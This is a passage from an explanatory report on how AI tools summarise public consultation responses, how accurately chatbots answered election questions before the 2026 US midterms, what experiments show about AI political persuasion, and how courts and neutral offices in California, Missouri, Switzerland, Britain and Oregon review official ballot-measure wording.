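The rewording is meant to make themes neutral by removing agreement or disagreement. In a consultation on the bypass, "the road will kill the high street" and "the road will revive the high street" could both become "effects on the high street". That avoids a loaded label, but a chart of 300 replies under this theme would not show whether people were hopeful or afraid. To find out, officials would have to combine the chart with the separate record of who agreed.

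### What people checked

The Commission compared Consult's work with that of human reviewers on a sample of replies and found that the two closely matched. The government reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match and each group had one. A tool that agreed with each group 60 percent of the time, independently, would agree with at least one of them 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

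The government's F1 scores are a fairer comparison. F1 combines *recall*, the share of a reviewer's themes that the tool found, with *precision*, the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer accepted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds two themes in a reply, noise and cost, and Consult finds only noise, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. In the water review, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, compared with 0.74 between the groups.

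In a larger evaluation, the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 replies to a consultation on disability benefits. They made no changes to Consult's themes for 73 percent of the replies that a single person reviewed. Consult scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Correcting its mistakes moved the common themes by an average of only half a place in the rankings. Consult did about equally well on replies from people with and without disabilities. Reviewers added themes almost three times as often as they removed them, so Consult was more likely to miss a point than to invent one.

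But the reviewers could see Consult's answer before giving their own, and they spent a median of 19 seconds on each reply. People in that position tend to accept the answer they are shown. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's own tool scored 0.75 against analysts who had not seen its answers, and 0.93 when reviewers started from its answers and corrected them. The two tests used different questions, so this effect may not explain the whole gap. Still, Consult's scores would probably have been lower if its reviewers had not seen its answers first.

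Campaign replies are a particular concern because they made up 96 percent of the responses to the water review. When the Incubator for AI first tested Consult on campaign replies about benefits, Consult scored about 0.42 and 0.46 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round with a single reviewer, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator finds this encouraging, but the score is hard to rely on because it nearly doubled between rounds.

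The Incubator for AI is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, by the innovation charity Nesta, describes Nesta's work with the Incubator on a way to involve the public in assessing such tools.

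### What a theme count hides

Even if Consult had labelled every reply correctly, the counts would depend on how officials had divided up the themes. One question in the water review asked whether local, regional and national responsibilities should change. Among the 9,922 people who explained why they should, the leading themes were:

| Theme | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Nationalisation | 21% |
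| Local and regional roles | 19% |
| Government responsibility and oversight | 12% |
| National leadership in water management | 9% |
| Stronger regulation and enforcement | 8% |

"Government responsibility and oversight" and "national leadership" are similar themes. Merging them would produce a theme mentioned by 12 to 21 percent of respondents, depending on how many mentioned both. At 21 percent, it would tie with nationalisation for first place, even though the replies were the same.

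The percentages also don't show who replied. Of those 9,922 explanations, 8,563 came through a single joint campaign by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The people who signed up hold real opinions, but they chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public. For this reason the Department for Transport advises its officials to write that a view was "dominant" instead of giving an exact percentage. Its tool also looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter a great deal. A chart of common themes would leave out, for example, one farmer's warning that the bypass would cross land that floods every winter.

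Officials lose more when they turn themes into a few sentences. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy, for which the government used several language models with human review. Mahajan compared 5,253 English responses on two topics with each topic's official six-sentence summary. Software scored how close each response was in meaning to the nearest summary sentence, and Mahajan counted responses scoring more than one standard deviation below the average as excluded. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9 percent of responses on education and 15.3 percent on trust.

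Those two percentages are less informative than the differences between groups, because about 16 percent of any bell-shaped set of scores falls below that line. On trust in AI, the summary left out 88 percent of the responses that expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, and none of those about building public trust. The pattern varied, however. The summary also left out half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation, while on education it covered nearly all of one sceptical group.

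Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen responses represented the participants better than the official sentences did, by 8 to 9 percent. Style may explain part of that gap, since members of the public probably write more like one another than like a ministry. The study also cannot separate the models' choices from those of the officials who reviewed their work. A government could still use the method on a draft by finding the group with the lowest scores and having someone read that group's responses before publication.

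Outsiders can do this only if they have the replies. Asked in Parliament in October 2025 about publishing the water review's submissions, a minister said that was for the Commission to decide, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Water Commission*. Consult has no appeal process because DSIT reasons that the tool makes no decisions. A respondent who thinks it misread a reply must take the matter up with the department that ran the consultation.

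## What chatbots tell voters and whether it changes minds

Several organisations tested chatbots' election answers before the American midterms of November 2026, and their headline failure rates ranged from 0 to 90 percent. States United, a nonprofit that works to protect elections, reported the lowest rate. In early 2026 it asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search common questions, such as how to register and who was running for governor, and found no factual errors in 402 responses. The highest rate came from Forum AI, a startup co-founded by Campbell Brown, who used to run news partnerships at Meta. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed on 90 percent of Forum AI's questions about the midterms.

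The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, published one of the most detailed tests of what chatbots tell voters, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models in English and Spanish, producing 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were about how to vote and five introduced false or misleading claims.

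The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, presented the major chatbots with conspiracy theories about elections. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, describes the results in an interview by Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Dewey Square Group tested seven AI products for a nonprofit that October.

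| Tester | Subject of the questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | How to vote and who is running | A factual error | 0% |
| Dewey Square Group | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| ISD | How to vote (English answers) | Wrong, outdated or incomplete information | 29% |
| Brennan Center | Election conspiracy theories | An inaccuracy or a bad citation | 50% |
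| Forum AI | The midterms | A factual error, partisan lean or poor source | 90% |

The rate rises as testers count more kinds of fault. Forum AI's 90 percent figure combines three checks, only one of which measures accuracy. Nearly 36 percent of the election answers in its test contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

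Forum AI collected 12,542 answers to 3,136 questions on many news topics. Almost a quarter of the answers failed its neutrality check, and about 15 percent cited foreign state-controlled media. Even if no answer failed twice, adding those shares to the 36 percent would give only about 75 percent. So either the election answers were more slanted or worse sourced than the rest, or answers can fail the source check for reasons other than citing state media.

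### Wrong facts and missing ones

A zero error rate can also mislead, because a response that makes no claims can't be wrong. During States United's study, Google began replacing its written summaries for election questions with lists of links, and all 79 responses from one of the study's three test set-ups were lists. ChatGPT wrote full answers, but 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor left out candidates. Only 39.4 percent of its answers mentioned the state's official election website.

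In ISD's test, 16 percent of the English answers about voting were incomplete, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were inaccurate. In its summary, ISD counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12 percent after rounding, as potentially misleading in a way that could affect someone's ability to vote. But its coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that definition, 29 percent of the answers could have affected someone's ability to vote.

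Chatbots omitted some facts more often when a question didn't ask about them directly. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an ID number on their ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without the digits if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the exception. A voter would usually have needed to know about the rule already to get a full account of it. The same could happen with a tax measure that has a little-known exemption.

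Results also varied between chatbots. In ISD's test, 89 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 84 percent for Gemini and between 61 and 66 percent for the other four models. In Forum AI's test, about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, compared with 25 percent for Gemini, 41 percent for Claude and 43 percent for Grok. Every model ISD tested gave worse answers in Spanish. Overall, 55 percent of Spanish answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of English ones, mainly because the Spanish answers left more out.

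The format of a question also affects how accurately chatbots answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC news. The best ones answered over 90 percent correctly when choosing from a list, but scored 11 to 13 points lower when they had to write the answer. More than 70 percent of the errors happened because the chatbots failed to find the right information.

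These results are still much better than those from the previous presidential election. In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News reported that testers in 2024 judged more than 60 percent of election answers from Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral to be inaccurate.

Chatbots may do better on voting rules nationally than ISD's figures suggest, because ISD chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute. It also tested most of the models through developer interfaces, which can lack the election safeguards in the public apps. Chatbots may do worse than the figures suggest on other civic subjects. Elections, as de la Fuente and colleagues point out, get far more official guidance and news coverage than less visible public processes. A county tax measure, for example, may have one official page and two campaign websites. The ISD and States United scores also do not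 measure how well chatbots explain what such a measure would do, which is a different task from giving a registration deadline.

### Poor sources and slant

A poor source does not necessarily make an answer wrong. Forum AI found that Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state-run tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. That is an odd source, but the answer could still have been right. The Brennan Center found broken links or misleading citations in a third of answers, and Norden told Hendrix that many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. Citing a deleted page is a mistake by the chatbot, but the reader has also lost access to the official source.

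Testers disagree about whether chatbots rely on partisan websites. ISD found no tendency to cite them, and 60 percent of the citations in answers about how to vote led to government sites. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two news researchers who say that voters looking up candidates get partisan talking points presented as neutral news. Both can be right, because election offices publish registration deadlines but do not evaluate candidates. A question about the merits of the county sales tax is more like a question about candidates.

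Slant is the fault most relevant to framing and the hardest to measure. Forum AI tested it partly with pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt said voter ID laws protect democracy and the second said they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both prompts, and Grok took the conservative position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. Among slanted answers about the election, 92 percent of ChatGPT's leaned left and 76 percent of Grok's leaned right.

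Forum AI used AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86 percent of the time. That is good agreement for such a subjective question, but the judges still disagreed with the experts about one answer in seven. If almost a quarter of answers fail a check, some of those failures may be the judges' mistakes.

### False claims that others have already debunked

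Chatbots did much better at rejecting falsehoods. In ISD's test, the models refuted false or misleading claims in 91 percent of the English answers and supported them in 1 percent. The Brennan Center's researchers posed as sympathisers with election conspiracy theories and kept challenging the replies, but every chatbot disputed every theory. Norden had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to flatter users.

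NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reports a similar result. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, although Google's summaries debunked most of the stories.

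NPR counted muddled answers as failures, even if they included a useful warning. When asked about a false report that thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI treated the report as genuine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

A chatbot that can refute propaganda will not necessarily handle framing well. Journalists had already checked the propaganda stories, and a chatbot with web access could find their work. The models ISD tested did worse on less concrete claims, such as those about "ballot harvesting", the collection of other people's ballots. Five of the six failed to refute the premise of a question about it in North Carolina. Nobody publishes a fact-check of a framing such as "The measure keeps the sales tax at its current rate", because the sentence is true.

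### Chatbots as voting advisers

Some voters want a recommendation instead of an explanation. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested the quality of one model's advice using survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes and spending, immigration and climate policy, on a scale from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to that person, from 1 to 5. Gemini then had to name a party. The researchers compared its choice with that of a simple formula based on experts' estimates of the parties' positions:

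match = −(sum over the three issues of importance × |voter's position − party's position|)

A perfect match scores 0. Suppose a voter gives immigration an importance of 5, climate 3 and taxes 2. A conservative party is two points away on immigration and agrees on the rest, so it scores −10. A far-right party is one point away on immigration, three on climate and one on taxes, so it scores −16, and the formula recommends the conservatives. If Gemini wrongly placed the conservatives four points away on immigration, their score would fall to −20 and the recommendation would switch to the far-right party.

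Gemini's recommendation matched the formula's for just under 70 percent of voters. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with 19 percent for the formula and the roughly 15 percent who had voted for it. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2 percent, compared with 5 percent for the formula, and hardly ever recommended the smaller BSW. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may rate the conservative CDU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, or that the AfD may appear more often in its training text, but they cannot tell which. Since most studies find that models lean left, this is another sign that a general slant score poorly predicts how a model will behave on a particular task.

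For just over half of the voters, Gemini's choice was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had voted for, and for about 12 percent it was further away. People with little formal education or interest in politics gained the most, which is an argument for such advice. But this comparison counts as a mistake any other reason for choosing a party, such as its leader or its record in government. Few voters would describe themselves to a chatbot in six numbers, and the study covers only one model.

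### How well models persuade on purpose

None of these audits measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. The largest experiments on that question used models instructed to persuade. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of two leading candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump had a smaller effect on Harris voters. In Canada and Poland, models moved the other side's voters by about 10 points.

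Lin and colleagues also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. The models persuaded people mainly with relevant factual claims and evidence, though some of these were inaccurate.

A larger study in Science, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Additional training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27 percent. Encouraging a model to provide more information was especially effective. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained.

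Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a short persuasive message written by the same model. The conversations had 41 to 52 percent more effect, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds as much. Text can therefore change opinions without any back-and-forth, at least when it is written to persuade.

### When nobody tells the model to persuade

Most chatbots that explain a law have not been told to argue for a side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without that instruction. In the study, 1,523 Americans considered one proposal each on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For every topic, the researchers used models whose earlier answers about it had been especially conservative or especially liberal. They told some of these models to argue for that side and others only to stay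 on topic and behave naturally. Participants talked to the model for three minutes and then supported or opposed the proposal. For comparison, some talked to a model that presented both sides, or had no conversation.

| Condition | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|
| Model argues for one side | 10.6 percentage points more than a natural conversation |
| Model behaves naturally | −0.2 points, no detectable effect |
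| Model presents both sides | Statistically indistinguishable from no conversation |

The sample for natural conversations was large enough to rule out an effect of roughly 4 points or more on the table's scale, the smallest effect the researchers had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. An effect of about 1 point would still fit the data.

The experiment does not show that lopsided explanations are harmless, because the natural conversations may not have been lopsided. Only 50 percent of them ended on the side the model had favoured in the earlier tests, compared with 60 percent of the steered ones. So a model that takes a liberal position on a questionnaire may not argue for either side when someone asks about a tax proposal. Aldahoul and colleagues also put users' questions from 1,019 real ChatGPT conversations about politics to five newer models. Three AI judges all gave usable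 ratings for 883 of these questions. On those, depending on the model, 64 to 80 percent of answers were rated neutral by at least two judges, so the answers may have contained little that could influence users.

The topics also made persuasion difficult. Most Americans already have views on gun control and immigration, while in studies of ballot wording, the largest effects were on measures that voters knew little about. The researchers recorded opinions immediately after each conversation, so they would have missed any influence that builds up over months of use.

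An earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), reached a different conclusion. In it, 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with three models that had no instruction to favour either one. About 20 percent of Trump supporters reduced their support for him. This figure compares people's answers before and after the conversation, and some people would change an answer anyway if asked twice. The randomised comparison by Aldahoul and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence, though it concerned policies instead of candidates. Neither study tested how an ordinary chatbot summary of a little-known measure affects voters, which is what someone with a ballot would most need to know.

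### What a warning does

A short warning can weaken a model's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) report two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent. Measured in points, the pooled reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale.

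In one of the experiments, some people also learned which position the model would argue for. This specific warning did not work significantly better than the general one, so developers and deployers could add a general warning without working out which way each answer leans. However, the experiments tested only a warning shown just before a conversation, and people may soon stop reading one that appears under every answer.

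Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. When DiGiuseppe and Robison told people that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its corrections of economic misconceptions persuaded them less. Among people who received no message, 34.4 percent abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1 percent of those who received the strongest warning. That warning also slightly reduced general trust in chatbots, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust.

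The difference in wording may explain this. Orchinik and Rand's warning was about a general weakness of language models, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. The general warning seems safer for an explanation of a tax measure, because it gives readers a reason to look for missing arguments without suggesting that a political opponent wrote the answer.

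### From persuasion to framing

The persuasion experiments apply most directly to explanations that someone has slanted on purpose, such as those from a ballot helper run by the campaign against the county sales tax. In the steered conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues tested, participants did not know about the model's instructions and saw what looked like an ordinary informational chat. An effect of around 10 points is a reasonable warning about such a helper, but it was measured after one conversation in an online experiment rather than during an election campaign, and much of it would probably fade before a vote a month later.

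These experiments provide much less evidence about unintended framing. They show that a selection of facts can change opinions, and emphasis framing also works by selecting facts. But a persuasive model selects every fact to support one side and keeps answering objections, while an ordinary explanation may favour the tax in one sentence and its opponents in the next. Unintended framing therefore probably has less influence, and the experiment with natural conversations suggests that its effect on opinions about familiar issues is often too small to detect.

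A small effect could still matter if it reached many people. If a campaign's ballot helper reaches 1,000 voters and moves 10 percent of them from yes to no on the county tax, it changes 100 votes. If 10,000 voters ask a popular chatbot that happens to describe the measure unfavourably, moving 1 percent of them would change the same number. Nobody has shown that ordinary explanations have even this 1-point effect, but the experiments so far are too imprecise to rule it out.

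## How courts and neutral offices check official explanations

Some democracies let voters challenge the official description of a ballot measure in court. Others test the wording before the vote or publish a second opinion beside the official description.

### Three verbs in California

In California the attorney general, an elected politician with a party, writes the ballot label for each citizens' initiative in at most 75 words. The law requires the label to be true and impartial. The nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office writes a much longer account for the voter guide, and the label must include its estimate of the measure's effect on public finances. Critics often accuse attorneys general of slanting their labels but complain much less about the analyst, as Elmendorf and Spencer (2013) report in *Are Ballot Titles Biased?*

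Voters who object can sue shortly before the guide goes to print. The courts defer to the attorney general, and a label stands if "reasonable minds may differ" about whether it is good enough. Judges have applied this test to single verbs.

Proposition 14 (2010) created primaries in which the top two candidates advance regardless of party. The legislature wrote the measure's ballot label itself and said that the measure "reforms" primary elections. An appeals court consulted dictionaries, concluded that "reform" implies improvement, and ordered the word replaced with "changes".

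Proposition 32 (2012) would have banned unions and corporations from giving money directly to candidates. Attorney General Kamala Harris wrote in the ballot label that it "restricts" such gifts. Supporters sued because they wanted voters to know that the gifts would stop entirely, and a judge ordered the word changed to "prohibits".

California's Proposition 25 (2010) let the legislature pass a budget by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. Attorney General Jerry Brown's ballot label included the phrase "retains two-thirds vote requirement for taxes". The Chamber of Commerce argued that voters would think they had to vote yes to keep that requirement. A trial judge agreed, but an appeals court upheld the label. It found that most voters would not read "retains" that way, and that mentioning taxes was reasonable because budget debates usually involve them.

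"Restricts" understated what the measure would do and "reforms" praised it, so a judge could identify the fault using the official text and a dictionary. "Retains" was accurate, and the complaint was about what readers might infer from it. The two sentences about the county sales tax, one using "keeps" and the other "raises", are also accurate, so a California court would probably let an official print either.

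Judges may also accept a label because it repeats the measure's own words. Proposition 209 (1996) banned "discrimination or preferential treatment" by the state on grounds such as race and sex, and the label used the same phrase. Opponents said the measure's real purpose was to end affirmative action, which is how its supporters had described it in public. An appeals court upheld the label, although the attorney general who wrote it had also written the official rebuttal to the opponents' arguments. Copying a measure's wording helps avoid mistakes, but if the sponsors chose that wording to win votes, the label adopts their framing.

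### Looking for partisan bias in the labels

Elmendorf and Spencer used initiatives dating back to 1974 to test whether attorneys general slant ballot labels to help their party. They first calculated each label's Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates reading difficulty. A difficult label may lead weaker readers to skip a measure or vote against their own views, so they expected Democrats to write unusually easy labels for close, divisive measures and Republicans to write unusually difficult ones.

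Most of the results did not fit. In competitive contests, Republicans wrote less readable labels for very conservative measures than for centrist ones, but they showed no such pattern on liberal measures. Democrats' labels were less readable overall.

The researchers then gave university students the analyst's account of each measure, described as the work of a neutral expert, and asked whether the label was biased and in which direction. About ten students judged each label without knowing who had written it. Their judgments of bias depended significantly on whether they supported the measure. The results also leaned towards the theory that attorneys general act strategically, but that could have been due to chance.

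This does not show that the attorneys general were unbiased, because ten students are too few to judge a label reliably and a reading grade does not measure loaded verbs or missing consequences. But if people's opinion of a proposal affects how fair they find its description, their complaints are a poor measure of bias.

### How Missouri judges rewrote an abortion summary

Missouri's courts have been much less deferential. The secretary of state, another elected partisan, writes summaries of citizens' petitions in up to 100 words, and legislators can write summaries of their own proposals in up to 50. Neither may use language that is argumentative or likely to prejudice voters. KCUR's *Missouri courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language* (2026) reports that in the year and a half to June 2026, courts rejected or rewrote five summaries by Secretary of State Denny Hoskins and three by Republican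 legislators. Hoskins's first version lost in every challenge to his summaries that reached a ruling.

The clearest example is Amendment 3. In 2024, Missourians added a right to abortion to their constitution. The next year, legislators proposed repealing it and allowing abortion only in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, or in the first 12 weeks of pregnancy after rape or incest. Their summary did not mention the repeal. A trial judge found the summary unfair, and Hoskins rewrote it twice before the judge accepted it. Anna Fitz-James, a doctor who had submitted an abortion-rights petition in 2023, appealed, and in December 2025 an appeals court imposed its own wording. The table compares the versions, using the opinion in FindLaw's *Fitz-James v. Hoskins* and the final text in KCUR's *Missouri ballot measure to overturn abortion rights gets a rewrite*.

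| Subject | Legislators' summary | Hoskins's second revision | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 right | Not mentioned | "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024", in fourth place | "Repeal the 2024 voter-approved Amendment providing reproductive healthcare rights", in first place |
| Abortion after rape or incest | Allowed, with no time limit mentioned | Allowed, with no time limit mentioned | Allowed in the first 12 weeks |
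| New laws on abortion | "Ensure women's safety during abortions" | The same words | "Allow legislation regulating abortion" |
| Gender transition | "Protect children from gender transition" | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" | "Prohibit gender transition procedures for minors" |

Both earlier versions told voters that the amendment would "allow" abortions in certain cases. The amendment did allow them, but so did the existing constitution. A reader who did not know this could mistake a cut in abortion rights for an expansion. The judges therefore required a comparison with current law. They also wanted a plain description of the right instead of a section number that few voters would recognise.

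The judges also thought it common sense to begin with the repeal, since that was the purpose legislators had stated in the amendment's title. But they rejected Fitz-James's request to replace "repeal" with "eliminate", because "repeal" was accurate. The ruling is unusually useful as a precedent on framing because it covers the baseline, the order and an omission as well as word choice.

### Schools, a congressional map and the income tax

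In January 2026 the same appeals court corrected a plainer error. Hoskins had written that an initiative against public funding of private education would end programmes giving direct aid to students with special needs. But Hanshaw (2026) reports in *Missouri appeals court rejects secretary of state's ballot language* that the initiative contained an exception for disabled students. The judges added the exception to the summary.

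In April they turned to a new congressional map, which Republican legislators had drawn to help their party win seven of the state's eight seats. Opponents had petitioned for a referendum on it. Hoskins wrote in his summary that the new map would replace an "existing gerrymandered congressional plan that protects incumbent politicians". Gerrymandered districts are drawn to favour one party or group. He also wrote that the new districts kept more cities and counties intact, were more compact and better reflected how the state votes.

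Hoskins later admitted that the words about gerrymandering and incumbents were argumentative. A trial judge removed them, along with the claim about voting patterns, but considered the new map more compact because its districts looked more like squares, rectangles and hexagons. In the Missouri Court of Appeals' *People Not Politicians v. Hoskins* (2026), a witness pointed out that there are several ways to measure compactness. According to Hancock (2026), in *Missouri appeals court rewrites ballot summary for congressional map referendum*, the appeals judges removed the claims about compactness and cities because nobody could verify either from the law and the official maps alone. They kept the claim about counties because the old map split nine and the new one splits five.

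That left a summary with one true statement about the new districts, which favoured them, and no mention of their likely effect on which party wins. Requiring every claim to be verifiable removes exaggeration, but it can favour benefits that are easy to count over drawbacks that require a forecast. The judges also have limited power to add balance, because they may correct only the words they find unfair or insufficient. They even restored the word "existing", which the trial judge had deleted without giving a reason.

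In June the court considered Amendment 5, which would have required legislators to phase out the state income tax as revenue grew. It would also have let them extend the sales tax to currently exempt goods and services for five years. The legislators' summary began with the end of the income tax and said that the amendment would "modify" sales taxes. In *Missouri appeals court keeps tax overhaul on Aug. 4 ballot*, Keller (2026) reports that Chuck Hatfield, the challengers' lawyer, called the opening "a political commercial". The state's lawyer replied that a larger sales tax was only one option, since revenue might rise without it.

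The judges rewrote the summary to say that the amendment would "authorize the expansion of sales and use taxes" and weaken constitutional limits on taxing goods and services. The word "authorize" addresses the state's objection because it is accurate whether or not legislators use the power. The judges' reasoning would also apply to a summary that mentioned the county's new roads but left out the sales tax that pays for them.

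### The argument over who chooses the emphasis

Republican officials say Missouri's judges have gone too far. In *Appellate Court Rewrite of Amendment 5 Language*, the Governor's Office accused "three unelected judges" of misleading voters. According to KCUR, Attorney General Catherine Hanaway argues that legislators and the secretary of state have a right to emphasise what they consider most important, because voters elected them to do so.

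Hanaway is right that somebody has to choose the emphasis, and judges did so when they moved the repeal to the top. But Missouri law limits elected officials' choices by requiring an impartial summary. Partisanship does not explain the rulings well, because two of the trial judges who ordered changes were Republicans.

Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent. In the same KCUR article, Derek Clinger, a lawyer at the University of Wisconsin who studies state democracy, points out that officials rarely suffer any penalty when a court rejects their wording, while a campaign may have lost months and a lot of money. In 2025 Missouri's legislators passed a law that let Hoskins revise a faulty summary up to three times before a judge could step in. KCUR (2026) reported that the state's supreme court struck down the law in January 2026 because legislators had changed the bill too much before passing it.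 They could presumably pass the same rule again in a new bill.

In August 2026 voters rejected Amendments 4 and 5 (Hayes, 2026, *Supporters of Amendment 4 and 5 voice disappointment*). Amendment 4, whose summary a judge had also changed, would have made citizens' constitutional amendments harder to pass. In November voters rejected Amendment 3 (ABC News, 2026, *Missouri voters reject anti-abortion rights amendment, reaffirming 'reproductive freedom'*) and the new congressional map (Rosenbaum, 2026, *Missourians reject Trump-backed congressional map by defeating Proposition A*).

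Voters rejected all four of these Republican-backed proposals after courts had changed their summaries, but that does not show that the new wording defeated them. There was no vote on the old summaries for comparison, the campaigns were prominent, and Missourians had already supported abortion rights two years earlier.

Judges elsewhere accept wording that Missouri judges would probably reject. In Ohio in 2024, the official description of a proposed amendment against gerrymandering said it would require gerrymandering. The state's supreme court largely upheld the description, and voters rejected the amendment.

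### A Swiss vote annulled three years later

Missouri's courts can change a summary because somebody objects before the ballots are printed, whereas Swiss voters learned about the most serious fault in an official explanation two years after the vote.

In February 2016 Switzerland voted on an initiative against the "marriage penalty", the extra federal tax some couples pay because they are married. The government told voters that about 80,000 two-earner couples were affected. The initiative failed because only 49.2 percent of voters supported it, although it won in most cantons. In 2018 the government admitted the true figure was about 454,000 couples. Its tax office had left out couples with children.

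In April 2019, Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court annulled the result of a national vote for the first time. Swiss judges cannot review the government's booklet directly, but they can decide whether the information available before a vote allowed people to form their opinions freely. In this case, the correct figure was nearly six times the official one, which ordinary voters had no way to check, and the result was close. The initiative's sponsors withdrew it in 2020, so Switzerland never held a second vote.

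In 2011 the same court had refused to annul a 2008 vote on corporate tax, although that result was even closer, with 50.5 percent in favor. The government had not told voters that one provision, which lets companies return certain capital to shareholders tax-free, could cost billions of francs in revenue. The judges agreed that the government's information had been seriously deficient, but they let the vote stand because the law was already in force and companies had made decisions based on it.

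Annulling a no vote in 2019 disrupted little because the law had not changed, but annulling a yes vote would have meant undoing a tax reform. A court is therefore less likely to annul a vote when the government exaggerated the case for its own proposal than when it exaggerated the case against someone else's, provided the exaggeration stays hidden long enough.

Auditors later examined official forecasts too, which was sensible because few voters can recalculate a tax estimate. But audits and annulments do little about framing. In 2019 the court could point to a false number, and its case for annulment would have been much weaker if the booklet had given the right number in its last paragraph.

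### Testing the question in Britain

The UK Electoral Commission, an independent body, checks the wording of proposed referendum questions. It interviews members of the public to find out how they understand a question, consults campaigners and plain-language experts, and publishes its advice. Parliament, or the Scottish Parliament for a Scottish referendum, makes the final decision.

For Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed asking "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission found that "Do you agree" could lead people towards voting yes. After about 12 weeks of work, it recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", which the government accepted.

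In 2015 the British government proposed asking whether the United Kingdom should "remain a member of the European Union", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission advised against this because the question mentioned only one of the two outcomes. The ballot instead asked voters to choose between "remain" and "leave". Giving both comparisons for the county sales tax applies the same solution.

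Testing can catch a problem that lawyers would miss, because it shows how people read a question, not just what a dictionary allows. It would have been a good way to settle the argument over "retains" in California. But the Commission tests only the question. Its careful work on the 2016 ballot paper did nothing to balance the leaflet that the British government sent to households across the country, at a cost of over £9 million, to make the case for remaining in the EU.

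### A second opinion from other voters

Oregon tried adding an explanation by voters instead of correcting the official one. Its legislature made the Citizens' Initiative Review permanent in 2011 after a trial the year before. In each review, 20 to 24 randomly selected voters, balanced to resemble the electorate, study one ballot measure for several days. They question both campaigns and independent experts, then write a one-page statement with their main findings and the best arguments on each side. The state prints the statement in the official voter guide.

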